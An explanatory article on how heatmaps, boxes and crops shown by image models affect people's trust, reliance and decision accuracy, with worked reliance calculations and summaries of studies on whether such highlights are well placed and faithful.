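# How Seeing Where a Model Looked Affects Human Trust and Decisions

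## Trust, reliance and highlighted image regions

Image models take a picture and return an answer about it, such as a diagnosis, the name of a bird, or a yes or no. Many can also return a highlight, which is any marking of a region of the picture (a heatmap, box, mask or crop) that the makers present as showing what the model used for its answer. People who see a highlight may gain or lose trust in the model, and may accept answers they would otherwise have rejected. Researchers need to measure separately whether people's decisions improve.

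*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested how 85 doctors and medical students judged a model's suggested findings on chest X-rays. Each participant reviewed 80 X-rays, all with a suggestion from the model. For 20 of them, the suggestion came with a saliency map, a heatmap that software computes from the model's internal activity. The other 60 came with a written explanation, with both a map and an explanation, or with the suggestion alone. Participants marked each suggested finding as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The researchers chose cases so that the model was right 70% of the time, which gave them enough errors to study without making the model seem useless.

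The doctor has to judge both whether the patient has pneumonia and whether the marked region is the part of the image that bears on pneumonia. A highlight is well placed if it falls on that part and misplaced otherwise. The model's answer can be right or wrong in either case, so there are four combinations.

| | The answer "pneumonia" is right | The answer "pneumonia" is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Well-placed highlight | The heatmap covers the infected part of the lung | The heatmap covers a patch of collapsed lung, where a radiologist would also look, but the patch is not pneumonia |
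| Misplaced highlight | The patient has pneumonia, but the heatmap sits on the shoulder | The lungs are clear and the heatmap sits on the edge of the film |

In the X-ray experiment, three radiologists judged beforehand whether each suggestion was right and scored each explanation from 1 to 7 for how clinically correct its content was. A doctor on a ward has no such panel. Judging where the highlight should fall takes the same skill in reading X-rays as checking the suggestion itself.

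### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's belief that the model can be depended on. Reliance is what the person does with the model's answer, whether they accept it, reject it, or change their own answer. The distinction goes back to research on autopilots and factory controllers. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See argue that beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it (trust), which shapes an intention, which becomes behaviour (reliance) if circumstances allow.

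Circumstances often keep people from relying on a machine they trust. An operator may have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Circumstances can also increase reliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among the influences on reliance besides trust, so a doctor at the end of a long shift may accept suggestions without trusting the model any more than before.

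People can rely on a system too much or too little. Over-reliance means accepting wrong answers. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Under-reliance means rejecting right answers, as some paper-mill operators did when they refused to use automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives a medical example in which a doctor rejects an accurate AI diagnosis, which could lead to preventable deaths.

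For this reason more trust is a poor goal. A display that simply made doctors trust the model more would tend to raise their acceptance of its mistakes along with their acceptance of its right answers. What a designer should want is calibrated trust, which is high where the model is likely to be right and low where it is likely to be wrong. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, make this point about medical tools for the general public, whose users have no professional routine to catch an error. (XAI is short for explainable AI, the field that produces highlights and other explanations.)

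Lee and See add a further requirement called resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of machine capability. Someone whose trust hardly changes when the machine's capability varies widely has poor resolution, even if their average level of trust is about right.

### Seventy right answers in a hundred

Suppose a model answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 70 right. A person sees each answer and accepts or rejects it. Because there are only two options, rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one. If the person accepts 60 of the 70 right answers and 20 of the 30 wrong ones, they make 60 correct decisions by accepting and 10 by rejecting. The final accuracy is 70%, no better than the model alone. If they instead accept only 10 of the wrong answers and still accept 60 of the right ones, accuracy rises to 80%.

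| Right answers accepted (of 70) | Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | Agreement with the model | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | 100% | 70% |
| 60 | 20 | 80% | 70% |
| 60 | 10 | 70% | 80% |
| 70 | 10 | 80% | 90% |
| 50 | 30 | 80% | 50% |

Three of these people agree with the model on 80% of cases, and their accuracy ranges from 50% to 90%. The person who agrees least, on 70% of cases, is more accurate than the one who always accepts the model's answer.

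The general rule is short. Write *p* for the model's accuracy, *u* for the share of right answers that the person rejects and *o* for the share of wrong answers that the person accepts. For yes/no questions,

final accuracy = *p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*).

The person is more accurate than the model only when the wrong answers they catch, (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*), outnumber the right answers they reject, *pu*. In the example, both numbers were 10. As models improve, there are fewer wrong answers to catch and more right answers to reject. With a model that is right on 95 of 100 cases, a person who still rejects one right answer in seven loses about 14 correct answers and can fix at most 5 wrong ones, so under-reliance causes more errors than over-reliance could.

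Rejecting a wrong answer helps less when there are more than two possible answers. A doctor who correctly rejects "pneumonia" still has to work out what the patient has.

### How researchers measure them

Researchers usually measure trust with rating scales. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) traces many current scales to a 12-item checklist by Jian and colleagues, whose items range from deceit to reliability to integrity. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, argue that a minimal scale can consist of two questions, on whether the person trusts the machine's outputs and whether they would follow its advice. They recommend repeating such questions during the task, because one strange error can make a trusting user sceptical and a single rating at the end would miss the change.

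What people say about their reliance on an AI system is a weak guide to what they do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between self-reported reliance and actually following the system's advice, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. That work concerned language models, and the figure for highlighted images could differ. Even so, a rise in trust ratings does not by itself show that people accept more of a system's advice, let alone that they make better decisions.

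Counting agreement comes closer to measuring behaviour, but as the table shows, the count has to be split by whether the model was right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. When the advice was wrong, however, people corrected it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference well within chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped anyone tell right advice from wrong. If a model is right more than half the time, people can gain this much overall by accepting its advice slightly more often, whether it is right or wrong.

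Even split agreement leaves something out, because people sometimes agree with the model for reasons of their own. Schemmer and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore proposed a pair of measures for experiments in which people judge each case, see the advice, and judge again. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the formulas:

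- Relative AI reliance: among cases where the person's initial judgement was wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the person ended up right.
- Relative self-reliance: among cases where the person's initial judgement was right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person stayed right.

Suppose the person in the earlier example, who accepted 60 right answers and 20 wrong ones, had 60 of the 100 cases right before seeing any advice. They already agreed with 45 of the model's 70 right answers and switched to 15 of the other 25, so their relative AI reliance is 60%. They started with the right answer in 15 of the 30 cases where the model was wrong, and kept it in 10, so their relative self-reliance is 67%. Of the 20 wrong answers they accepted, 15 were mistakes they had already made, and in only 5 cases did they give up a right answer after seeing the model's advice.

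In an image classification experiment with 126 participants, *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)* found that explanations shown with confidence scores made people better at resisting wrong advice but worse at taking up right advice. Both effects need to be measured, since an explanation can improve one while worsening the other.

Readers should also check how a study calculates over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 papers and found no settled set of measures. Thirteen reported over-reliance and only eight under-reliance. The review calculates over-reliance as the number of correct initial decisions that people changed to incorrect ones on the model's advice, divided by all cases of initial disagreement. For the person above, that is 5 out of 40, or 12.5%. The simpler definition, wrong answers accepted out of all wrong answers,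 gives 20 out of 30, or 67%, for the same behaviour.

In 20 of the 22 papers, people made a decision before seeing advice and another afterwards, which the switching measures require. However, Ventura and colleagues cite earlier work in which committing to a judgement before seeing advice itself reduced over-reliance. Experiments of this kind may therefore understate how often people accept wrong answers when the image, answer and highlight all appear at once. Kayser and colleagues showed all three at once in their X-ray study, so they could not measure switching.

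*CX-ToM* (Akula, Wang and colleagues, 2021) defines justified positive trust as the share of the model's successes that a person predicts, and justified negative trust as the share of its failures that the person predicts. If the person in the example accepts exactly the answers they expect to be right, they score 86% on positive trust (60 of 70) and 33% on negative trust (10 of 30). *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) applied these measures to heatmaps, with 180 students and a model that classified photographs of birds.

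Neither score means much alone. A person who expects the model to succeed every time scores 100% and 0%, and a person who tosses a coin scores about 50% and 50%. Both pairs add up to 100, so only a total above 100 suggests that the person can tell successes from failures. In the example the total is 19 points above 100, and it would be 52 points above if the person accepted only 10 wrong answers. Akula and Zhu combine the two scores but call the result "reliance", which can be confusing because their measure records what people predict about the model, and a person who foresees a failure may still have no better answer to give.

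### Trusting an answer and trusting a model

A doctor may think well of a model and still doubt its answer on a particular X-ray. Another doctor who thinks little of the model may accept its answer because the infection is plain to see. Lee and See call this difference specificity. Highly specific trust changes with what a particular function can do at a particular moment, while less specific trust changes with how the whole system performs over the long run.

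The two kinds of trust affect each other. Kayser and colleagues repeatedly told participants that each type of explanation came with a different AI model, although the same image classifier was used throughout. Otherwise, participants' impression of the model from one type of explanation might have influenced their response to the next.

Ventura and colleagues measured both general trust and trust in individual predictions. Their 418 participants, a representative sample of UK adults, filled in a general trust questionnaire and rated 15 skin-lesion predictions, each shown with a saliency map. The researchers then compared the ratings with the model's actual performance. What participants learned beforehand about the model's limitations reliably affected calibration only in the case-by-case ratings, so the questionnaire alone would have missed the effect. However, participants could hardly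 separate their trust in a prediction from its trustworthiness or its likely accuracy, so the three case-by-case questions may have measured nearly the same opinion.

Trust in the model as a whole is of limited help in decisions about single cases. Someone who correctly believes that the model in the example is right 70% of the time, and has nothing else to go on, can do no better than accept every answer and be right 70% of the time. To reach 80%, they need some sign that differs between the 70 right answers and the 30 wrong ones. The placement of a highlight could be such a sign if it differs in this way and the person can tell a well-placed highlight from a misplaced one.

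## What makes a highlighted region right

If a heatmap for "pneumonia" highlights the patient's shoulder, the model may have based its answer on the shoulder, or it may have used the lung and the heatmap software may have put the colour in the wrong place. A doctor should doubt the answer in the first case, but a drawing error alone is no reason to doubt it. Both cases look the same on the screen, so it helps to know how software produces a highlight.

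### How software makes highlights

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017, is one of the most common ways of making a heatmap. They designed it for convolutional networks, which are image classifiers that pass a picture through many layers of small filters. In ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, these layers turn a picture 224 pixels wide into 2,048 grids of 7 by 7 cells. Each grid, called a feature map, has high values where some pattern, such as a texture or part of an object, appears in the picture. The network uses these maps to compute its score for each possible answer.

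To make a heatmap for one answer, whose score is *y*, Grad-CAM goes through four steps:

1. For every cell of every feature map, compute the gradient, which is how fast *y* would change if the value in that cell rose slightly.
2. Average the gradients over each map *A*ₖ to get the map's weight: *α*ₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*), where *Z* is the number of cells in the map.
3. In each cell, multiply every map's value by its weight, add up the results, and replace a negative total with zero: *L*(*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σₖ *α*ₖ*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)).
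4. Stretch the 7-by-7 result over the picture and colour it.

Suppose there were only two maps, with weights 0.5 and −0.25. A cell where the maps have values 3 and 2 gets 0.5 × 3 − 0.25 × 2 = 1 and appears warm. A cell with values 0 and 4 gets −1, which is set to 0, so it stays dark.

The heatmap therefore comes from numbers the model computed for this picture, but it is only a rough guide to which regions affected the score. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, which can differ from the effect of removing a whole region. The averaging in step 2 discards information about where in each map the score was most sensitive. Each cell also covers 32 by 32 pixels, which is too coarse to outline anything small.

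Heatmaps can also come from vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. These models split the picture into patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers. To produce each word of the answer, the model draws on the patches and the earlier words in proportions called attention weights. An attention map colours each patch by its weight. The weights are part of the model's computation, but each of its many layers has many sets of them, and someone has to choose which to show. A weight also measures how much the model drew from a patch, whether or not this changed the answer. After a few layers, the numbers for one patch include information from other parts of the picture.

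Some models write out the region as box coordinates. *SpatialCORE* (2026), for example, instructs the model to use whole numbers from 0 to 1000, with x running from left to right and y from top to bottom. The model generates the box as text, as it does the answer, and nothing in the procedure forces the answer to depend on the box. A box written before the answer can influence the words that follow. *GRIT* (2025) trains models to write boxes within their reasoning, and found stronger attention to the image in the reasoning after a box. This is weak evidence that the box affects the answer, because attention to a region does not establish that the region changed the answer.

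When a model crops an image instead of only drawing a box, it writes coordinates, and a program cuts out that region, enlarges it, and returns it to the model as a new image. The crop can then affect the answer, although the model may not use it.

Occlusion measures the model's behaviour most directly. The software covers one part of the picture at a time and records how far the score for the answer falls. But a blank square on an X-ray is itself unusual, so the model may react to the square as well as to the loss of what was under it.

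### Three standards

A highlight can be right in three ways. It is well placed if it agrees with the region an expert would mark, plausible if it convinces the person looking at it, and faithful if it matches the model's grounding, meaning the regions its answer depended on. For models that reason with crops, *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) splits faithfulness into two requirements: the visual steps must affect the answer, and they must contain enough information to reach it.

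A highlight can meet any of these standards and fail another.

| Case | Agrees with the expert? | Plausible? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier recognises a bird by its perch, and the heatmap covers the perch | No | No | Yes |
| A model settles on "green" from the whole picture, then draws a box round the cart in question | Yes | Yes | No |
| A model uses an infection partly hidden behind the heart and highlights it, but a student expects pneumonia in the open lung | Yes | Not to the student | Yes |
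| A heatmap covers a harmless scar that a student takes for disease, while the model used something else | No | To the student | No |

The perch example comes from *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, in which Somani and Prasad compared nine ways of making heatmaps for the same classifier. They also point out that a faithful heatmap can miss most of an object. If a classifier recognises aeroplanes by their wings, a heatmap that covers only the wings accurately shows what the model used, even though it leaves out the rest of the aeroplane.

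Researchers can also check, without using a highlight, whether the model's grounding is in the right place. *Where To Look?* (2026) measures how much each patch of the picture causally contributes to the model's output and how much the patch overlaps the box around the target object. A high correlation means that the model relies on the right part of the picture, although a heatmap of the same model could still be wrong.

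### Measuring placement

The usual measure of agreement with an expert is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the highlighted region and the expert's region divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the expert's box is 40 by 50 pixels (2,000 pixels), the highlighted box is 60 by 60 (3,600 pixels), and they overlap in an area of 30 by 40 (1,200 pixels). Together they cover 2,000 + 3,600 − 1,200 = 4,400 pixels, so the IoU is 1,200/4,400, or 27%.

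The same areas give two further measures. The highlight covers 1,200 of the 2,000 pixels in the expert's box, so its recall, also called ground-truth coverage, is 60%. Those 1,200 pixels are a third of the highlight's 3,600, so its precision, or saliency coverage, is 33%. It is useful to report the two separately because a highlight can reach 100% recall by covering the whole picture.

This problem affects real comparisons. In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) scored 11 existing highlighting methods against radiologists' boxes. On one dataset, an attention-based method had 99.9% recall but 39% precision, so its highlights covered about two and a half times the area of the radiologists' boxes. Its IoU was also 39%, higher than Grad-CAM's 34%. On a dataset with smaller boxes, the same method had 100% recall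 but an IoU of only 8%.

The edge of a heatmap's highlighted region also depends on the threshold chosen for how warm a pixel must be to count as highlighted. Xiong and colleagues raised the average IoU of a method called Integrated Gradients from 13% to 26% by tuning this threshold, without changing the heatmaps.

The pointing game avoids the threshold by checking only whether the warmest pixel falls on the object. In the worked example, the highlight passes if that pixel is among the 1,200 shared ones and fails otherwise. A heatmap can pass this test even if it highlights most of the picture.

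Boggust and colleagues combined overlap with correctness in a method called Shared Interest (2022). Their three measures, as Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, describe them, are IoU and the two kinds of coverage. Four patterns of overlap, each with a right or a wrong answer, make eight kinds of case:

| Overlap | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
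|---|---|---|
| The highlight and the object nearly coincide | The model used the object | The model used the object and mistook it for something else |
| The highlight lies within the object | Part of the object was enough | Part of the object was not enough |
| The highlight covers the object and much around it | The model used the object and its surroundings | The surroundings may have misled the model |
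| The highlight largely misses the object | The surroundings were enough | The model used something irrelevant |

Sorting thousands of pictures this way lets a researcher go straight to the suspicious ones, such as correct answers where the highlight misses the object. But every interpretation in the table assumes the highlight is faithful to what the model used, and overlap scores cannot measure that.

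Some researchers compare where a model looks with where people look. In *Mind the Gap*, Ryu and Wallraven (2026) tracked the eyes of 30 licensed drivers as they watched two-second traffic clips and predicted whether an accident would follow. They divided each frame into seven categories, such as vehicles, people and sky, and ranked the categories by how much attention each received relative to its size. They used gradients to rank the categories for models in the same way, then compared the rankings with Kendall's tau. Tau is the number of category pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. Seven categories make 21 pairs, so if the rankings agree on 17 and disagree on 4, tau is 13/21, or 0.62. Identical rankings score 1 and reversed rankings score −1.

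Of the models, InternVL-3 matched the drivers' attention most closely, but still less closely than the drivers matched one another. In the example scenes the researchers examined in detail, its agreement with the drivers was high (0.62 to 0.95) when their attention stayed on the same things and fell when it shifted to something new, such as an overpass. Prompts such as an instruction to watch the vehicles improved the open models' predictions by about 7%, but apparently did not bring InternVL-3's attention closer to the drivers'. More human-like attention was associated with higher accuracy in only one of six conditions. Gaze is also an uncertain standard for judging whether a highlighted region is right, because people look at things that turn out not to matter and can notice things without looking straight at them.

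### What people accept as a fit

A highlight that is too large can have the same IoU as one that is too small. A highlight that contains the object and is five times its size has an IoU of 20%, as does one that covers a fifth of the object and nothing else. Zhao and colleagues found that people were more accepting of highlights that were too large. They recruited 90 people, about half of them college students and the rest online participants with degrees, and showed them Grad-CAM maps from a ResNet-50 classifier, chosen for their imperfect fit. Each participant saw nine versions of a map at a time, drawn with different settings, and picked those that faithfully captured the object. They accepted an average of 3.6 versions when the map was too large and 2.4 when it was too small.

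The way a map was drawn also affected whether people accepted it. One group saw heatmaps, another saw contour lines like those on a hiking map, and a third saw masks, which show only the pixels above a threshold. For maps that extended beyond the object, people accepted an average of 4.2 versions drawn as contours, 3.9 as heatmaps and 2.6 as masks. The underlying maps were the same, so designers can make a highlight more plausible without making it more faithful. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people use the extra detail in heatmaps and contours to discount the weaker areas around an object, which a mask shows as fully highlighted.

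The participants judged only whether a map fitted an everyday object that the researchers had outlined, not whether a model was right. A doctor who has to find the infection before judging the heatmap has a harder task, and the preference for large highlights may be weaker or stronger there.

### When no single region is right

All of these measures assume that someone can draw the right region. For many questions, an outline of the object is enough. But birdwatchers also use habitat to identify species, so a perch or a patch of reeds can be real evidence, even though a highlight on it scores zero against an outline of the bird. Such context is a shortcut rather than sound evidence if it goes with the label in the training pictures but not in the pictures the model is later used on.

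Other findings depend on how parts of the image relate to each other. To judge whether a heart is enlarged, doctors rely partly on the cardiothoracic ratio, the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest. A box around the heart leaves out the chest's width, and a box around the whole chest hardly narrows down where to look. Xiong and colleagues note that their tests may have excluded evidence such as this ratio.

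Judging whether a highlight is right is even harder when the model says a finding is absent. The answer "no pneumonia" depends on both lungs being clear, so a small highlight in one lung would be misleading even if it accurately showed where the model responded most strongly. A faithful highlight might have to cover both lungs, which would make it look much like a highlight for a disease that affects both. Xiong and colleagues asked only about findings that experts had marked on the X-ray, so the right answer was always "yes" and their scores do not apply to negative answers.

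Even a perfect highlight shows only where the evidence was. In the earlier example of a patch of collapsed lung, the same heatmap could accompany a diagnosis of "pneumonia" or "collapsed lung".

Judging a heatmap is hard partly because people can bring different questions to it. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) sort these questions by whether they compare answers ("Why husky and not shih-tzu?" rather than "Why husky?") and by how broad the answer is ("Why dog?" rather than "Why husky?"). A highlight over the whole animal may answer "Why dog?" well but not help explain the choice between two breeds, which might depend on the shape of the muzzle. Standard Grad-CAM explains the score for one answer. To compare the breeds, one could use the difference between their scores as *y* in the formula, and the heatmap might look quite different. Elisha and colleagues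 argue that existing tests of faithfulness mostly cover the question about a single answer, and they propose four new measures to include the others.

### Evidence on faithfulness

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) gave an early warning that some heatmaps barely depend on what a model has learned. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroyed what it had learned, and made the heatmaps again. A faithful heatmap should change drastically. Grad-CAM's did, but some popular methods produced nearly the same picture as before, because they mostly traced edges in the image. A heatmap that passes this check depends on what the model learned, but it may still not mark the right evidence.

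Different methods also produce different highlights for the same model. Somani and Prasad compared Grad-CAM with LIME, which hides groups of pixels and fits a simple formula to the resulting changes in the score. On everyday photographs, the IoU between the two methods' highlights was often below 40%. Each may capture something real, but a person who sees only one does not know what the other would have shown.

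Heatmaps can also change while the model's answer stays the same. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, found that changes too small for a person to see could move heatmaps onto irrelevant parts of a picture without altering the prediction. The models belonged to the CLIP family, which matches pictures with text. A moved heatmap is not always false, because a model could in principle reach the same answer from different evidence after such a change. But if someone may have tampered with the picture, an unchanged answer doesn't guarantee that the heatmap is accurate.

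The chest X-ray study by Xiong and colleagues tests faithfulness more directly. The researchers started with questions of the form "Is there evidence of [a finding] in the image?" that a model had answered correctly. They kept a case only if the model's answer changed when an image editor removed the finding from the region experts had marked, and stayed the same when they edited the rest of the X-ray. In the remaining cases, the model probably depended on the experts' region, so a faithful highlight should fall there.

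Across six open vision-language models and three datasets, at most about a third of a model's right answers passed. Gemma3-4B, a small general-purpose model, answered 85% of the questions on one dataset correctly, but only 3% of all its questions passed. Some of the right answers that failed may have come from a habit of saying "yes", since "yes" was always right. Others may have failed because the model used evidence both inside and outside the box, or because the editor left traces of the finding. The low figures therefore do not prove that the other right answers had nothing to do with the experts' region.

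Even on the cases that passed, highlights often missed. Grad-CAM's average IoU was 34%, 9% and 20% on the three datasets. Prompting the models to name the region they had used gave 8%, 2% and 8%. The researchers' own method, MedFocus, divides the X-ray into anatomical parts such as the left lung, blacks them out one at a time, and highlights the part whose removal most reduces the probability of the original answer. MedFocus reached 54%, 15% and 33%. Its anatomical parts come from the dataset on which it scored 54%, which may have helped it there. On the dataset where it scored 15%, ordinary occlusion reached 14%.

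For models that request crops, researchers can replace the crop and see what happens. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, did this with six open models, returning a random piece of the same picture whenever a model asked for a region. On a test that requires finding small details, accuracy changed as follows:

| Model | Accuracy with the requested crops | Accuracy with random crops |
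|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Thyme | 83.2% | 82.2% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 86.4% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1% | 30.4% |
| Mini-o3 | 87.8% | 23.6% |

DeepEyes and Thyme did about as well with the wrong crops, so the regions they requested had little effect on their accuracy on this test. The large drops at the bottom of the table overstate how much the other models needed the right crop, because these models often detected that the crop was wrong and kept requesting new ones until they ran out of attempts, which happened in 85% of Mini-o3's runs. When the researchers forced a final answer, accuracy recovered somewhat but remained well below normal.

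Wang and colleagues also found that in 71% of Qwen3-VL-8B's individual runs, either the model already strongly favoured the right answer before its first crop or no crop made a measurable difference. The figure was 73% for DeepEyes and 35% for Mini-o3. So a model can depend on its crops for some questions and request them needlessly for many others.

*Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) helps explain the result for DeepEyes. When asked about the colour of a cart, the model wrote that the cart was green, gave its answer, and only then zoomed in. In 84% of cases, it had stated or implied its final answer before it saw the crop. Pixel Reasoner inferred an answer early for only 22% of questions, but it also often responded as if the target were visible when the crop did not contain it, so early answers cannot be the whole explanation. All of these tests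 used open models. Wang and colleagues could not run theirs on closed commercial systems because those systems do not let outsiders replace the crops.

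## Whether a well-placed highlight predicts a right answer

A well-placed highlight is a reason to trust an answer more only if such highlights are more common with right answers than with wrong ones. For example, a model's heatmap might cover the infected lung every time its diagnosis is right. If its heatmaps are just as well placed when the diagnosis is wrong, their placement gives a doctor no reason to accept one diagnosis over another.

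### Diagnostic value

The diagnostic value of a highlight is how much its placement changes the probability that the answer is right. Suppose the earlier model, which gets 70 of 100 yes/no questions right, has well-placed highlights for 80% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Then 56 right answers and 18 wrong ones have well-placed highlights, so 76% of the answers with well-placed highlights are right. Of the 26 answers with misplaced highlights, 14 are right, or 54%.

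Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, does this calculation for any rates. Write *p* for the model's accuracy, *a* for the share of right answers with a well-placed highlight and *b* for the share of wrong answers with one. Then

P(right | well placed) = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

P(right | misplaced) = *p*(1 − *a*) / (*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)).

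| Well placed among right answers (*a*) | Well placed among wrong answers (*b*) | Chance of being right after a well-placed highlight | Chance of being right after a misplaced one | Accuracy if a person accepts only answers with well-placed highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 76% | 54% | 68% |
| 90% | 30% | 88% | 25% | 84% |
| 80% | 80% | 70% | 70% | 62% |

In the first row, a person who rejects every answer with a misplaced highlight loses 14 right answers and catches 12 wrong ones. They end up with 68% accuracy, slightly worse than someone who accepts everything. A misplaced highlight is therefore not enough reason to overturn an answer, but it is informative enough to be a good reason to look at the X-ray again. In the second row, the same policy loses 7 right answers and catches 21 wrong ones, so it improves accuracy.

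The calculation is quicker in odds. A well-placed highlight multiplies the odds that the answer is right by *a*/*b*, and a misplaced one multiplies them by (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*). In the second row, the odds start at 70 to 30, and a well-placed highlight triples them to 210 to 30, a probability of 88%.

If a model is right 95% of the time and the rates in the second row apply, an answer with a misplaced highlight is still right 73% of the time, so a person with no other information should accept it.

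### Counts from visual question answering

To find *a* and *b*, researchers have to sort answers by whether the answer and the region are each right. The clearest counts come from visual question answering, where a model answers written questions about pictures. These counts are about the model's grounding, which a faithful highlight would match.

Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, proposed a test in which a model answers each question three times: with every object in the picture, with only the objects relevant to the question, and with only the irrelevant ones. The model's grounding counts as good if its answer, whether right or wrong, stays the same with only the relevant objects and changes with only the irrelevant ones.

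Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, applied the test to two models, UpDn and LXMERT, which are much older than current vision-language models. They used questions whose answers followed the same pattern as in training and questions where that pattern had shifted, so that a model could not do well by guessing the usual answer. Their counts give these probabilities:

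| Dataset and questions | Model | Right when grounding was good | Right when grounding was bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA-CP-large, same pattern | UpDn | 77% | 61% |
| GQA-CP-large, same pattern | LXMERT | 84% | 66% |
| GQA-CP-large, shifted pattern | UpDn | 64% | 39% |
| GQA-CP-large, shifted pattern | LXMERT | 73% | 47% |
| VQA-HAT-CP, same pattern | UpDn | 56% | 61% |
| VQA-HAT-CP, shifted pattern | UpDn | 45% | 46% |

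On GQA-CP-large, good grounding was a moderately useful sign that an answer was right. In the first row, 29% of right answers had good grounding, compared with 16% of wrong ones, so good grounding multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 1.8. The gap was wider on the shifted questions, probably because guesses based on patterns learned in training failed more often there.

On VQA-HAT-CP, the relationship disappeared or slightly reversed. This dataset has only 36,000 training questions, compared with 645,000 in the other, and its markings of relevant regions come from a different source. Reich and Schultz cite earlier findings that the quality of these markings and the kind of question strongly affect what researchers conclude about grounding. A designer therefore can't assume that diagnostic value measured on one set of questions will hold for another.

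Even where good grounding helped, it was rare. In the first row, the largest group, 46% of all answers, was right with bad grounding. Reich and Schultz argue that this group would be empty in an ideal test, because a right answer would require both good grounding and sound reasoning. Then *a* would be 100%, and any answer with a faithful but misplaced highlight would be wrong. In their tests, the group made up between 28% and 50% of all answers, which they attribute to shortcuts.

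The test may also confuse poor grounding with an answer that changes easily. If a model gives two answers nearly equal probability, removing any object might change its answer, and the test would count the question as badly grounded even if the model had used the right objects. Wrong answers may change more easily than right ones, which would account for part of the gap.

A person sees the highlight, not the grounding itself, so errors in the highlight make it less useful for predicting whether an answer is right. Suppose a highlight correctly shows whether UpDn's grounding was good for four in five of its right answers and four in five of its wrong ones. The 77% and 61% in the first row would then become 70% and 62%.

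Reich and colleagues scored how well different methods ranked the relevant objects highest for the UpDn model. Attention scored 61% on questions with good grounding and 27% on the rest. Grad-CAM scored 10% and 9%, so by this measure it barely separated the two groups. It separated them better on a second score, which measured the extent to which irrelevant objects ranked highest (54% on questions with good grounding and 67% on the rest).

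Newer benchmarks often combine answers and regions in one score. *VISTAQA* (2026) requires a model to answer a question and mark the exact pixels that support the answer. Its score for each question is the geometric mean of answer quality and region quality (the square root of their product), so a right answer with 25% overlap would score 50%. Even the strongest systems scored poorly, so answers and evidence often fail to match. But a right answer with a useless region and a wrong answer with a perfect region both score zero, so *a* and *b* can't be calculated from the combined score.

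### Right answers that did not depend on the region

Highlights lose diagnostic value when a model can be right without using the relevant region. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), models received evidence in layers, and nearly three in ten right answers came before the layer that supported them. Gemini-3.7-Flash gave the right answer in 83% of cases, but it did so after the supporting evidence had arrived in only 59% of cases. For an early answer, a highlight drawn later on that evidence could look convincing even though the evidence could not have produced the answer.

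*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports similar results for medical images. Researchers took 452 chest X-rays on which radiologists had marked a finding, covered the marked region and repeated the question. This changed 17% to 28% of all answers, right or wrong, from the multimodal models that used the image. For Gemma-4-26B, it changed 30% of the right answers but at most 28% of all answers, so the model's right answers probably depended on the region slightly more often than its wrong ones.

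Covering an area of the same size elsewhere changed fewer answers, so the marked region did matter. Relevant and irrelevant areas were harder to separate for oedema, a build-up of fluid that can spread through both lungs. In one version of the test, covering a supposedly irrelevant area changed between a third and 58% of the right answers about oedema. The radiologists' boxes may have left out some of the evidence, or the covering itself may have disrupted the models.

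### Wrong answers from the right region

Highlights are also less useful for spotting errors when a model attends to the right region but still answers incorrectly. In *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) studied this with questions about text in photographs, such as the name on a sign. They compared the attention inside the box around the answer with the average for boxes of the same size elsewhere. In most layers of BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL, the answer box received more attention than that average, by a similar margin whether the model answered correctly or not. A heatmap of that attention would therefore have done little, at least on average, to help a viewer tell right answers from wrong ones.

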